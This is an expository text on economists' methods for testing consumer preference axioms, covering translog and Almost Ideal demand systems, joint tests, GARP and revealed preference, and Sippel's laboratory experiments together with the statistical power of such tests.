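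Economists turned to flexible forms to avoid building in such patterns. A flexible form has enough parameters to match any utility function closely around one combination of prices and income, including how demand there responds to small changes in either. Laurits Christensen, Dale Jorgenson and Lawrence Lau proposed the translog, short for transcendental logarithmic. The usual version is a formula for indirect utility V, the highest utility the shopper can reach at given prices and income:

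ln V = −Σᵢ αᵢ ln(pᵢ/m) − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ln(pᵢ/m) ln(pⱼ/m).

A standard result called Roy's identity turns indirect utility into demand by comparing how fast V falls as a price rises with how fast it rises with income. When the αᵢ sum to one, it gives the budget shares

wᵢ = (αᵢ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ln(pⱼ/m)) / (1 + Σₖ Σⱼ γₖⱼ ln(pⱼ/m)).

If every γᵢⱼ is zero, the shares are the constants αᵢ and the form reduces to Cobb–Douglas, so the γs measure departures from constant shares. Simpler forms of preferences correspond to restrictions on the parameters, so *The Structure of Consumer Preferences* (Jorgenson and Lau, 1975) could use the translog to choose among these forms instead of imposing one. In the manual's fit to the 4,160 households, a 1 per cent rise in food spending raises purchases of flour-based foods by 0.87 per cent and of proteins by 1.09 per cent, whereas Cobb–Douglas would have fixed both figures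 at 1.

Deaton and Muellbauer (1980), in *An Almost Ideal Demand System*, started from the cost function, the least a household must spend to reach a given level of utility. Differentiating their formula with respect to prices leads to the shares

wᵢ = αᵢ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ln pⱼ + βᵢ ln(m/P),

where P is an index of the general price level. These parameters are easier to interpret than the translog's. If the price of good j rises by 1 per cent while real spending m/P stays the same, the share of good i changes by about γᵢⱼ/100. A positive βᵢ makes good i a luxury and a negative one makes it a necessity, and the good's spending elasticity is 1 + βᵢ/wᵢ. So a food that takes a fifth of the budget and has a β of −0.05 has an elasticity of 0.75. Utility maximisation also requires that γᵢⱼ = γⱼᵢ and that the γs for each good sum to zero, and a researcher can either impose these restrictions or test them.

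If the researcher replaces P with an average of log prices weighted by budget shares, the equations become linear and easy to fit. Deaton and Muellbauer also designed the system to describe the total demand of many households as well as the demand of one. According to the scientific background to Deaton's 2015 Nobel Prize, the system and its extensions were still widely used in universities and in policy evaluation. The best-known extension adds the square of log real spending, so a good can be a luxury for poor households and a necessity for rich ones.

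The choice of form can change the economic conclusion. When Blanciforti and Green fitted Stone's system to four groups of food, meat and a miscellaneous group that included dairy products, eggs and sugar came out as luxuries within the food budget, while fruit and vegetables did not. In the Almost Ideal system, meat was still a luxury, but fruit and vegetables were now one too, and the miscellaneous group no longer was.

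More flexible forms need more parameters. For twelve goods, Stone's system has 23 free parameters and the Almost Ideal system has 88. Flexible forms can also lack the guarantee, which Cobb–Douglas and CES provide, that the fitted equations are consistent with utility maximisation. Barnett and Serletis report that most popular flexible forms satisfy the theory only over a small range of prices and incomes. Outside that range, the fitted equations may describe purchases that no utility maximiser would make. Later forms, including the quadratic extension of the Almost Ideal system, typically satisfy the theory at almost all points in a sample.

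Another approach adds terms to the formula as the sample grows. In 1981 Ronald Gallant proposed doing this with a series of sines and cosines, so that the fitted function can approach any continuous function. One result sets the number of parameters at the number of observations raised to the power 2/3, or about 100 for 1,000 observations.

### What practitioners gain from the formula

Economists who fit such models usually want to answer practical questions. Blanciforti and Green give the example of a policymaker who asks how a sharp rise in housing or energy prices would affect spending on food. A prediction that allows half the possible ways to spend a budget may be of little use, whereas a fitted formula always gives a single prediction. If shopper B has 4 to spend at prices (1, 1), her earlier purchases imply only that she will buy something between (3, 1) and (1, 3). Cobb–Douglas utility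 with α = 0.5 predicts (2, 2). It predicts the same for C and A, although GARP gave no usable forecast for either.

Welfare figures work the same way. Suppose the price of good 1 doubles after B's first trip, taking prices from (1, 2) to (2, 2), and we want to know how much extra money would leave her as well off as before. With α = 0.5, the cost of reaching a given utility is proportional to the square root of p₁p₂, so it rises by a factor of √2. She would need 7.07 instead of 5, or 2.07 more. Her two purchases alone show only that the answer lies between 0 and 2.50. An extra 2.50 would be enough because it would let her buy her old bundle at the new prices. But she might need nothing, because her original 5 still buys the bundle (0, 2.5). That bundle also cost exactly 5 on the first trip, and neither purchase shows that she likes it less than the bundle she chose then.

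With a formula, researchers can also learn from short records and from many people at once. Pollak and Wales (1969), in *Estimation of the Linear Expenditure System*, estimated a complete system of demand equations from 18 annual observations of American consumption per head, from 1948 to 1965. In the food survey, each household appears only once. One purchase can't violate GARP, and it gives very little evidence of how that household would respond to other prices. If the researcher assumes that the households share the same parameters, apart from differences due to the number of adults and children, their purchases can be treated as 4,160 observations of one demand system. But an unrecorded difference in taste may then look like a response to prices or income.

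Practitioners also point out that real records contain errors. Barnett and Serletis repeat the complaint that non-parametric tests are all or nothing. An error model allows for scatter in purchases, and fitting it averages the scatter out. If a shopper's budget share typically strays from α by 0.1, and the errors on different trips are independent, the average over 25 trips will typically be within about 0.02 of α.

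The formula does not have to be exactly true. *Nonparametric Analysis of the Mixed-Demand Model* (Hjertstrand, 2022) explains that researchers can use the fitted equations for forecasts, elasticities and welfare analysis, but that the approach is satisfactory only if the assumed form is a good approximation to the true one. Flexible forms were meant to make that condition easier to meet, and *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP* (Alston and Chalfant, 1992) reported that their use had become "virtually obligatory" in applied work. Alston and Chalfant still asked how anyone could know that another flexible form would not have given different results. This doubt matters most for questions like the policymaker's, because two forms that agree closely at the prices in the sample can give quite different answers about a sharp price rise that nobody has yet observed.

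## Why a joint test can leave the axioms assumed

A researcher who fits a formula to a shopper's purchases relies on at least four assumptions:

- The axioms: her preferences are complete and transitive.
- The functional form: her utility function follows the assumed formula for some values of its parameters.
- The error model: her actual purchases scatter around the best ones in the assumed way.
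- Stable preferences: she ranks bundles the same way throughout the record.

Her receipts can conflict with the four together, but a conflict does not show which of them is false. Economists call a test of this kind a joint test. A maintained hypothesis is an assumption that a test relies on without testing it. Hjertstrand points out that any statistical inference from a fitted demand system tests the hypothesis of interest jointly with the functional forms and error structures.

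### The argument step by step

1. The purchases bear on the four assumptions together, not on the axioms alone.
2. Under formulas such as Cobb–Douglas and CES, every permitted value of the parameters gives a complete and transitive ordering.
3. So no parameter value describes a shopper who violates the axioms, and the fit returns an ordering whatever she bought.
4. If the fit is poor, the researcher can put the misfit down to larger errors or switch to another formula. Both repairs keep the axioms, provided that the new formula also implies them.
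5. A researcher who makes only such repairs will keep the axioms whatever the record contains, and has therefore assumed them.

A joint test does not have to leave the axioms assumed. The fourth step describes a habit, which a researcher can break by, for example, checking the same purchases against GARP.

The second step limits what a bad fit can show. The formula already implies the axioms, so assuming them as well changes nothing. If we reject the formula, the shopper may have a different ordering or none at all. Cobb–Douglas fitted both shopper A and shopper C badly, though only A had violated GARP.

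A good fit is better news for the axioms, because if the formula is true, so are they. But the strength of this evidence depends on a comparison. By Bayes' theorem,

P(axioms true | purchases) / P(axioms false | purchases) = [P(purchases | axioms true) / P(purchases | axioms false)] × [P(axioms true) / P(axioms false)].

To calculate the first ratio on the right, a researcher needs a model of how people who violate the axioms shop, and the Cobb–Douglas family contains no such model. A researcher who considers only that family has in effect assigned zero probability to the axioms being false, and no observed purchases can raise that probability.

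### Axioms as restrictions on parameters

Economists can also start from a more general formula, in which some parameter values describe purchases that no utility maximiser would make. They then test whether the data fit the values that utility maximisation requires. Two of these requirements, homogeneity and Slutsky symmetry, have received most of the attention.

Homogeneity requires a shopper to buy the same bundle when all prices and her budget change in the same proportion, because she can afford exactly the same bundles as before. In the Almost Ideal system, this means that the γs in each share equation sum to zero. If those for food summed to 0.03 instead, doubling all prices and the budget would raise food's share by 0.03 × ln 2, or about two percentage points. Someone with intransitive preferences could still satisfy homogeneity, as long as her purchases depended only on what she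 could afford.

Slutsky symmetry is more closely tied to transitivity. Suppose the price of good j rises slightly and the shopper gets just enough extra money to afford her old bundle. The change in her purchases of good i, per unit of the price rise, is

sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ · ∂qᵢ/∂m.

Symmetry requires sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ. If a compensated rise of a penny per gram in the price of butter makes her buy two grams more margarine, then a compensated rise of a penny per gram in the price of margarine must make her buy two grams more butter.

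The terms sᵢⱼ and sⱼᵢ are equal because both are second derivatives of the least she must spend to reach a given level of utility. When the price of good j rises slightly, this cost rises by the price increase times the quantity of good j she buys, so that quantity is the derivative of the cost with respect to the price of good j. Differentiating again with respect to the price of good i gives the same result as differentiating in the opposite order, provided the cost function is smooth.

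A violation of symmetry resembles a money pump. Suppose the price of good i rises slightly, then the price of good j, then the first price falls back and then the second, and the shopper is compensated exactly at every step. A utility maximiser ends with her original budget. If symmetry fails, the shopper's final budget differs from the original by roughly the difference between sᵢⱼ and sⱼᵢ times the product of the two price changes. If the prices change in one of the two possible orders, she ends up richer, although each step was supposed to leave her exactly as well off. If she obeys homogeneity and spends her whole budget, this can happen only with three or more goods, because with two these conditions already imply symmetry.

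If demand also satisfies a condition called negativity, one can recover a utility function from the demand. Negativity implies that a compensated rise in a good's price never makes the shopper buy more of it.

The usual test compares a fit that imposes the restriction with one that does not. To test homogeneity in the Almost Ideal system, a researcher can divide each price by one of them and calculate an F-ratio for each share equation, as Healthcare Economist explains in a summary of Deaton and Muellbauer's paper. The F-ratio measures how much imposing the restriction worsens the fit, relative to the unexplained variation. Symmetry links parameters in different equations, so the researcher has to test it on several equations together.

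Such a test can count against the axioms, because some of the formula's parameter values now violate them. But it still tests a restriction on the parameters of a formula. If no parameter values make the formula match the shopper's true demand, the best-fitting ones may violate symmetry even though her demand satisfies it.

### Violations recorded as error

An error model can hide violations even when the general formula allows for them. Suppose a shopper spends 5 on every trip. At prices (1, 2), she spends a fifth of that money on good 1 in half of her trips and four fifths in the other half, in no particular order. She does the same at prices (2, 1). On average she spends half of her money on good 1 at both sets of prices, so Cobb–Douglas utility with α = 0.5 fits her average purchases perfectly, no matter how many trips we observe.

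Yet she buys (1, 2) on some trips at the first prices and (2, 1) on some trips at the second. These are shopper A's two purchases, which violate GARP. The model treats the whole violation as error. That may be correct if she wants to spend equal amounts on the two goods and keeps misjudging the amounts. But if she has no settled preference between the goods, the model assumes one for her, and we cannot tell from her average purchases which is the case.

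The F-ratio itself shows how erratic choices can protect a restriction. For n observations, k parameters and q restrictions, it is

F = [(SSR_restricted − SSR_general)/q] / [SSR_general/(n − k)],

where SSR is the sum of squared residuals. A violation that the general formula can describe makes the numerator larger. A violation that it cannot describe adds to SSR_general, and so to the denominator. Suppose one restriction raises the sum of squares by 0.2, with n − k = 20. If SSR_general is 0.5, F is 8, well above the 5 per cent critical value of 4.35. If erratic purchases double SSR_general to 1 and leave the 0.2 unchanged, F falls to 4 and the researcher no longer rejects the restriction. So less consistent behaviour can make it easier to pass.

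### Rejections on American and British data

In 1975 Christensen, Jorgenson and Lau used their translog form to test the theory of demand on American consumption data from 1929 to 1972, and rejected the theory. Gallant observed in *On the Bias in Flexible Functional Forms and an Essentially Unbiased Form* that the rejection could mean the theory was false, the translog was the wrong formula, or both. He repeated the test with his own form, the series of sines and cosines.

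The data divide each year's purchases into durables, nondurables and services. Only two of the share equations are independent, because the three shares sum to one. If a single consumer maximises utility, both equations come from the same indirect utility function and must have the same values for its parameters. Gallant first fitted each equation with its own parameters and then forced the two sets to match, which imposed 22 restrictions. The statistic measuring the resulting loss of fit was 67.1, whereas it would exceed about 40 in only one sample in a hundred if the restrictions held. When he corrected for errors that carry over from one year to the next, the statistic was still 64.2.

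Gallant concluded that nobody could show the translog had caused the earlier rejection. He added that this did not prove the translog was unbiased.

His result makes it less likely that the functional form is at fault, but the other assumptions remain. Both formulas use prices divided by total spending, so they imply homogeneity and could not test it. The figures add up the purchases of a whole country, and a population of consistent shoppers with different tastes need not behave like one consistent shopper. The period includes the Depression and wartime rationing, which makes it hard to believe that one demand system held throughout. The statistics are also less secure than the 1 per cent level suggests, because Gallant's unrestricted fit had 44 free parameters for 88 observed shares and the critical value he used is only a large-sample approximation.

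Deaton and Muellbauer rejected homogeneity when they fitted the Almost Ideal system to postwar British data. They suspected that the model neglected how purchases depend on the past. A later study tested this idea on British data for 1954 to 1980 by adding habits and durable goods to the system's utility function. The static version clearly violated both homogeneity and symmetry, and its errors were correlated from year to year. In the dynamic version, both restrictions easily passed and the correlation disappeared.

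Madden (1994) tried to reconcile conflicting earlier results by examining the same sensitivity with Irish data, varying the dynamics, the error structure and the variables left out of the equations.

### How far a wrong form can distort a test

Gallant also measured the bias in the translog directly, using a simpler hypothesis, additivity. Indirect utility is additive if it is a sum of functions, each depending on one good's price divided by total spending. In the translog, this means that γᵢⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ. Gallant took an additive utility function that fitted the American data realistically, treated it as the truth, and calculated how often a translog test at the 1 per cent level would reject additivity.

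The test would reject additivity 87 per cent of the time even if the true function were additive. As the true function moved away from additivity, the rejection rate rose to about 99 per cent and then fell to 92 per cent for the function fitted without any restriction. A rejection was therefore only about 1.06 times as probable for that function as for an additive one, so it gave almost no evidence for one over the other. The corresponding test with Gallant's own form would reject 1 per cent of the time under additivity and almost always under the largest departures from it.

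The translog can match a smooth function closely near one combination of prices and income, but a regression minimises the average error over all the prices in the sample. If the true function is additive but not quadratic in the logarithms of prices, nonzero cross terms may improve the fit. The test then counts them as evidence against additivity.

Additivity is not a preference axiom, and many consistent shoppers violate it, so the 87 per cent figure does not estimate how often the translog wrongly rejects utility maximisation. Gallant chose additivity because a similar calculation for demand theory as a whole would involve too many parameters, and there is no convincing way to specify the alternative.

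### A different verdict from GARP

In 1982 Varian tested annual data on postwar American consumption against GARP and found no violations. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function therefore rationalises all of the data exactly.

Varian's result does not establish that the translog caused the 1975 rejection, because his data start later and Gallant's form had led to the same rejection as the translog. The GARP test may also have missed real violations. Alston and Chalfant point out that it is unlikely to find any when income grows much more than relative prices change. A pass shows that Americans' total purchases fit at least one ordering, not that Americans, singly or together, actually maximised anything.

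When a record of purchases passes GARP but fails a parametric restriction, the rejection must depend on something the researcher has added, such as the formula or the error model. Passing GARP means that some utility function fits the purchases exactly, so the purchases alone cannot refute the axioms. Alston and Chalfant report that Australian consumption of beef, lamb, pork and chicken in the 75 quarters from 1970 to 1988 passes GARP. They infer that a researcher could justifiably impose homogeneity and symmetry on these data, although the restrictions might still fail in a particular formula.

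The two tests can also disagree because GARP allows ties. Suppose a household has 100 to spend on two goods that each cost 1, and buys 40 of the first and 60 of the second. Over the next ten years both prices and the budget gradually double, and its purchases gradually shift to 50 of each. Either bundle would have cost the whole budget in any year, so under GARP the two are tied, as is every bundle in between. A researcher who fits share equations will find that the share of the first good rises by ten percentage points when all prices and the budget double, and will reject homogeneity.

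Both results are correct. The purchases could have come from a household that is indifferent between all these bundles, but not from one that has a single best bundle for each budget, as most demand equations require. The household's tastes may also have changed because it had a child, in which case it may have chosen its single best bundle every year. If so, the false assumption was that its preferences were stable, and neither test could have shown that.

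### Poor fit and flexible forms

Researchers do reject formulas that fit badly, most convincingly when they know from elsewhere how large the errors should be. If a shop's records are accurate to within 2 per cent and the shopper rarely makes mistakes, residuals of 13 percentage points cannot be ordinary errors. But such residuals don't show whether the formula or the axioms are at fault. To find out, the researcher has to compare the misfit with the smallest misfit that any ordering could achieve, which requires a method that splits the misfit between the formula and the axioms.

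Statistical significance is a poor substitute for such a method, because a significance test can reject a restriction that is wrong by a trivial amount when there are many observations and miss a large violation when there are few. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-fit in optimizing models*, argues that what usually matters is whether a departure from optimising behaviour is economically significant.

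Flexible forms reduce the dependence on one formula, but a researcher still has to choose among them. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* describes earlier work in which the translog behaved better when the elasticities of substitution were close to one, and the generalised Leontief was a good choice when they were close to zero. So a researcher needs to know roughly what the elasticities are before they can choose well.

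Changing the flexible form can reverse a test's result. In *Unbiased Determination of Production Technologies*, Gallant reanalysed data on American manufacturing from which Ernst Berndt and David Wood had estimated a translog cost function. They had tested whether capital, labour and energy form a group separable from materials, meaning roughly that the best mix within the group does not depend on the price of materials. The translog test rejected separability at the 1 per cent level, whereas the test using Gallant's form accepted it at the 10 per cent level. On related data, tests using Gallant's form and an earlier flexible form both rejected constant returns to scale.

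In the same work, Gallant proved that for some of his tests the true rejection rate approaches the nominal one when the hypothesis is true and the sample and the number of terms grow together. The proof assumes that the researcher knows how the errors vary together, and it does not cover the separability test. It also deals only with the functional form, and adding more sines and cosines cannot correct for a change in tastes or for mistakes that the error model describes wrongly.

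### Duhem's problem

Every scientific test depends on auxiliary assumptions. As the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century, a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. A defender of fitted models can therefore say that these models are in the same position as any other theory, and that the GARP test has auxiliary assumptions too.

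This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a joint test is worthless, but it is less effective when the formula implies the axioms. In Duhem's problem, a test can fail because of the theory or because of other assumptions, and scientists can check those assumptions separately. When astronomers blamed Uranus's odd orbit on an unseen planet, they could point a telescope at the place where it should be, and found Neptune. But nobody can look up the true formula for a shopper's utility. *Are consumers rational?* describes such functional structure as typically nonverifiable. And if every formula under consideration implies the axioms, replacing a bad formula with a better one will never lead the researcher to drop the axioms.

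Demand economists did have formulas that could violate homogeneity, and they rejected homogeneity many times without giving up the theory of consumer behaviour. Keuzenkamp and Barten (1995), in *Rejection without falsification*, interpret these tests as a series of sophisticated specification searches, in which each rejection led economists to look for a better model of demand. They argue that the tests were not deliberate attempts to falsify the theory. In 1947 Samuelson had already wondered how much economic theory would change if homogeneity or symmetry proved false, and suspected that it would change very little. Hausman, in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*, finds that economists in general respond to mistaken implications by changing the model, but rarely the fundamental axioms.

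It can be reasonable to keep assuming the axioms after a joint test rejects. Suppose an economist is 95 per cent sure that homogeneity holds but only 50 per cent sure of the formula, and regards the two as independent. Her test rejects 5 per cent of the time if both are true and 90 per cent of the time if either is false. After a rejection, she should still be 91 per cent sure of homogeneity, but only 9 per cent sure of the formula. If she had been certain of the formula, the same rejection would have reduced her confidence in homogeneity to 51 per cent. How much she learns about homogeneity depends mostly on how well she can establish the formula by other means.

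If an economist keeps changing the specification until a restriction passes, the pass is weak evidence for the restriction. Suppose homogeneity is false and the economist tries ten specifications, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of rejecting it. The probability that at least one fails to reject is about 65 per cent. Specifications fitted to the same data are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative. The dynamic model of British demand has more in its favour than most such changes, because it also removed the correlation between the errors of successive years. That correlation was a reason to distrust the static model whether or not homogeneity held.

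## What a test without a functional form still assumes

A researcher who checks receipts against GARP needs no formula for utility and no error model. Even so, a violation counts against completeness or transitivity only if several other things are true:

- The shopper ranked bundles the same way on every trip.
- She bought the best bundle she could afford and made no slips.
- The receipts describe the bundles as she saw them, and she knew what she was buying.
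- Nothing missing from the receipts, such as food already in her freezer, affected how she ranked the goods they list.

In *The Problems of Testing Preference Axioms with Revealed Preference Theory* (2004), the philosopher Till Grüne concluded that we learn next to nothing about the preference axioms from such tests, even in a laboratory. He argued that it is unclear what exactly a researcher is testing, that the choice axioms can plausibly fail for good reasons, and that the tests rest on unstated assumptions about beliefs.

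### What a violation can mean

Grüne, in his doctoral thesis *Rational Causes*, lists five ways to interpret behaviour that contradicts the preferences a researcher has ascribed to someone:

- She made a mistake, and may agree that she did if the researcher asks her.
- An outside cause, such as exhaustion or drugs, overrode her preferences.
- The researcher misdescribed her options.
- The theory of preference is wrong.
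- Her preferences changed.

Only the fourth counts against the axioms. Grüne reserves it for systematic deviations that a rival theory can explain, so a single odd purchase would almost never qualify.

Afriat's theorem is a partial reply to the first claim. Purchases violate GARP exactly when no locally non-satiated ordering rationalises them, so it is clear what a violation refutes, but not why no such ordering fits. A behaviourist, who takes preferences to be summaries of choices, need not ask why, while a mentalist must, but can often rule out the other explanations one at a time, for example by interviewing the shopper or shortening the time between her choices.

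Müller (2004), in *Autodetermination in Microeconomics*, argued that the textbook theory of demand has empirical content only as a whole, and that as a whole it implies false factual claims. If he is right, tests teach us about the whole theory rather than about transitivity. *Testing Preference Axioms in Discrete Choice experiments* makes a complaint close to Grüne's, that researchers had used surveys of hypothetical choices to test completeness and transitivity without saying which model of preferences they were testing.

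### The last apple

A variant of an example by Amartya Sen illustrates Grüne's second claim. A host passes a fruit bowl to a guest. When the bowl holds only an apple, the guest takes nothing. When it holds an apple and an orange, she takes the apple. She violates property α, and therefore WARP, as Ben did with his drinks. Yet her preferences make sense, because she likes apples but doesn't want to leave the others without fruit.

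The violation disappears if we describe her options by what she leaves as well as by what she eats. With the first bowl, she can then choose the last piece of fruit or nothing. With the second, she can choose an apple with some fruit left over, an orange with some fruit left over, or nothing. Both choices fit an ordering that puts the apple with fruit left over first, nothing second and the last piece of fruit third. We can still test the new description. If a bowl holds an apple and a pear, she should take some fruit, because she prefers an apple with fruit left over to nothing.

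But we could go further and include the whole menu in the description of each option. Cleo chose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. Under the new description, she chose "tea when the alternative was coffee" over "coffee when the alternative was tea", and so on. Her three choices now involve six different options, so they cannot form a cycle. Describing options this way removes every violation from any record. A person who tossed a coin for each pair of drinks would produce a cycle a quarter of the time under the ordinary description, and never under this one. As Grüne says in his thesis, a theory whose outcomes are too specific is empty, because it can explain only exact repetitions of past choices.

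### Limits on redescription

The philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He used this rule to defend expected utility theory against a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes fits both choices. But winning nothing may be worse if you turned down a certain million, and if we count winning nothing with and without that history as two outcomes, the conflict disappears.

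Broome's rule also lets us redescribe the guest's apple, since we have good reason to care whether others go without fruit. The rule helps less with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from George Schumm. Someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the balls of the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. To remove this cycle, we would have to treat box 1 next to box 2 as a different option from box 1 next to box 3, although she would take home the same three balls.

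The rule requires a researcher to decide what it is rational to care about before testing whether someone's preferences are rational. Two researchers who decide differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same choices.

A more empirical limit is to fix the description in advance and test it on new choices. We could offer the guest the last apple in the bowl when nobody else is there to want it. If she still refuses, politeness was the wrong explanation. This is also the best reply to Grüne's second claim. The choice axioms can fail for good reasons, but each reason has further implications that a researcher can check.

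A test's assumptions are harder to check when the chooser cannot explain its choices. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, notes that most choice tests on animals assume that an animal's preferences do not depend on which options are available. People use the results to recommend how to keep animals.

### What the chooser believes

A menu can also convey information. In an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when offered salmon or steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he orders steak, because he now thinks the cook is skilled enough to prepare it well. His tastes have not changed, but his choices violate WARP.

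Prices can convey information too. Shopper A spent four fifths of her money on whichever good was more expensive. If she took a high price as a sign of quality, she thought she was buying mostly high-quality items on both trips, and she never made the comparisons that a researcher infers from her receipts. Her ranking of goods whose quality she knows may still be complete and transitive. A researcher who interprets her violation of GARP as intransitivity implicitly assumes that she did not judge quality by price.

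Grüne's third claim is therefore right about shop receipts, where we can only guess what buyers believed. It is weaker for experiments, because an experimenter can show people the goods, explain the rules and set prices independently of quality.

### Preferences that change

A preference ordering describes a person at one moment, but it takes time to observe enough choices to test it. Grüne's thesis notes that economists generally admit that tastes change in the long run but assume they stay fixed during the period under study. No theory specifies how long that period may be.

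If tastes could change between any two trips, every record would pass the test, just as it would under unlimited redescription. Grüne therefore accepts a change of preferences as the explanation only when nothing suggests a mistake or an outside disturbance and the researcher can identify something that might have caused the change. This requirement is still loose, because the known causes don't always change preferences. Billboards for a low-carbohydrate diet, for example, persuade some people but not others.

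Marriage is one possible cause. In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tested whether people in couples have the same preferences as single people. Economists often assume they do when they use the purchases of singles to infer what goes on inside a couple. Because surveys record what a couple buys together, not what each partner wants, Hubner treats a couple as two people with their own preferences who decide jointly, and uses a version of GARP for such households. He pairs each partner with a single person of the same sex and checks whether the couple's purchases would still make sense if the partners had the preferences that the two singles revealed.

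One mismatch is weak evidence against stable preferences, because people differ. But if preferences are stable, some mixture of matching pairs must reproduce the purchases of couples, single men and single women across the population. Hubner rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in Dutch, Russian and Spanish panels.

Hubner observed nobody getting married or separating, so his result concerns the mix of preferences in the two groups rather than a change in any particular person. He also assumes that people choose partners for their characteristics and not for who they are. Because he uses each household's purchases over a short period to classify its preferences, he has to assume that those preferences were stable during that period.

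A household can violate GARP even if nobody's tastes change, because two people with different tastes may take turns shopping. Suppose two partners have stable Cobb–Douglas utility functions, and one always spends a fifth of the budget on good 1 while the other always spends four fifths. If the first shops when prices are (1, 2) and the second when they are (2, 1), their combined purchases are exactly those of shopper A, which violate GARP.

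### An experiment designed to meet the assumptions

Sippel (1994), in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, tried to remove as many of these doubts as possible. Each subject came alone to his laboratory at the University of Bonn and had to spend an hour there, with nothing to do except consume the goods they had ordered. The eight goods were video clips, a computer game, magazines, cola, orange juice, coffee, sweets and snacks. Before the hour began, the subject filled in ten order sheets with different prices and budgets. Sippel then drew one sheet at random and gave the subject the goods ordered on it.

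Subjects made all ten choices in one sitting, usually within 30 to 40 minutes, so their tastes had little time to change. They could not store goods or bring in others from outside. Prices were in an artificial unit unrelated to shop prices, which gave subjects little reason to read them as signs of quality. A computer added up the cost of each order, and subjects could correct nearly all their orders until they were satisfied.

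In an earlier study of 38 psychiatric patients who bought goods with tokens, half behaved inconsistently, but recording errors could explain all but two of the inconsistencies. Some patients also received food from visiting relatives.

Sippel ran the experiment twice, with these results:

| | Subjects | Violated WARP | Violated GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Second experiment | 30 | 22 | 19 |

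In the first experiment, far more subjects violated WARP than GARP because of two sheets with equivalent budgets. All prices and the money available were 15 per cent higher on one sheet than on the other, so subjects could afford the same bundles on both. All 11 subjects who violated WARP ordered different bundles on these two sheets, which GARP allows because a subject may be indifferent between them.

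In the second experiment, Sippel tested one assumption about beliefs directly. He set each later budget so that the subject could afford the bundle chosen on the first sheet. A subject who knew this might have chosen the first bundle strategically, to get larger budgets later. Sippel explained the rule to 15 of the 30 subjects. Eight of them violated GARP, compared with 11 of the other 15. He did not find the difference significant, but with groups this small, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

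Mistakes may still explain some of the violations. Sippel changed the recorded orders one at a time, raising the quantity of one good by up to 100 per cent and reducing another to keep the cost the same. Most verdicts did not change, but he could make subjects consistent if they had violated GARP only once or twice. The median number of violations in the second experiment was one, so at least five of the 19 violators had only one. Mistakes are a less plausible explanation for subjects who violated GARP many times. For those subjects, the main remaining assumption is that they filled in each sheet as if it were the only one.

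Sippel also considers Sen's example of someone who violates the axioms on purpose to confuse the observer. He replies that a well-designed experiment gives nobody a reason to do this.

### The power of a GARP test

A pass is also hard to interpret, because people with no preference ordering may pass too. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a violation when the axioms are false. To calculate it, we have to assume how people without an ordering choose, and the usual assumption is that they choose at random.

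For the budgets of shoppers A, B and C, we can work it out exactly. Let w be the share of her 5 that a shopper spends on good 1 at prices (1, 2), and v the share at prices (2, 1). Her first bundle is (5w, 2.5(1 − w)). At the second prices it costs

2 · 5w + 2.5(1 − w) = 2.5 + 7.5w,

so she could afford it on the second trip if w ≤ 1/3. Her second bundle is (2.5v, 5(1 − v)). At the first prices it costs

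2.5v + 2 · 5(1 − v) = 10 − 7.5v,

so she could afford it on the first trip if v ≥ 2/3.

With two trips, she violates GARP if both conditions hold, unless both bundles cost exactly 5 at the other prices. If she picks w and v independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that exception has probability zero and each condition holds with probability 1/3, so she violates GARP with probability 1/9.

Eight out of nine random shoppers therefore pass. The bare fact that B and C passed is only 9/8 times as probable if they maximise utility as it is if they choose at random. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now be about 53 per cent confident that they maximise utility.

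A random shopper is more likely to fail the test if she makes more trips. With five trips at each set of prices, she violates GARP whenever at least one w is at most 1/3 and at least one v is at least 2/3, which happens with probability (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or about 75 per cent.

Rising budgets, by contrast, lower the test's power. If she had 8 to spend on the second trip instead of 5, the power with two trips would fall from 11 to 6 per cent. With 11 to spend, it would be zero, because the budget lines would no longer cross. She could not have afforded any of her possible second bundles on the first trip, so no choices could violate GARP.

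National statistics often have this problem. *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency* (Sippel, 1996) found only one pair of crossing budgets in American consumption data from 1947 to 1987.

With many goods and trips, researchers estimate power by simulation, following Bronars's *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987). They keep the observed prices and budgets, generate random purchases that use up each budget, and count how many simulated records violate the axiom. The R Documentation page *bronars*, which describes a command for this simulation, traces the idea of a randomly choosing consumer to a 1962 paper by Gary Becker.

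Sippel reports that Bronars ran 200 simulations on American aggregate data and found surprisingly high power. But Bronars divided the totals by population, which made more budgets cross. His result therefore does not show that passing the test on the undivided totals is very informative.

Low power also weakens claims that tastes were stable. In a 1988 study that Sippel cites, James Chalfant and Julian Alston found negligible violations of WARP in purchases of meat. They concluded that people had moved from red meat to chicken because of prices, not a change in taste. The less likely a change in taste was to produce violations, the weaker the evidence for this conclusion.

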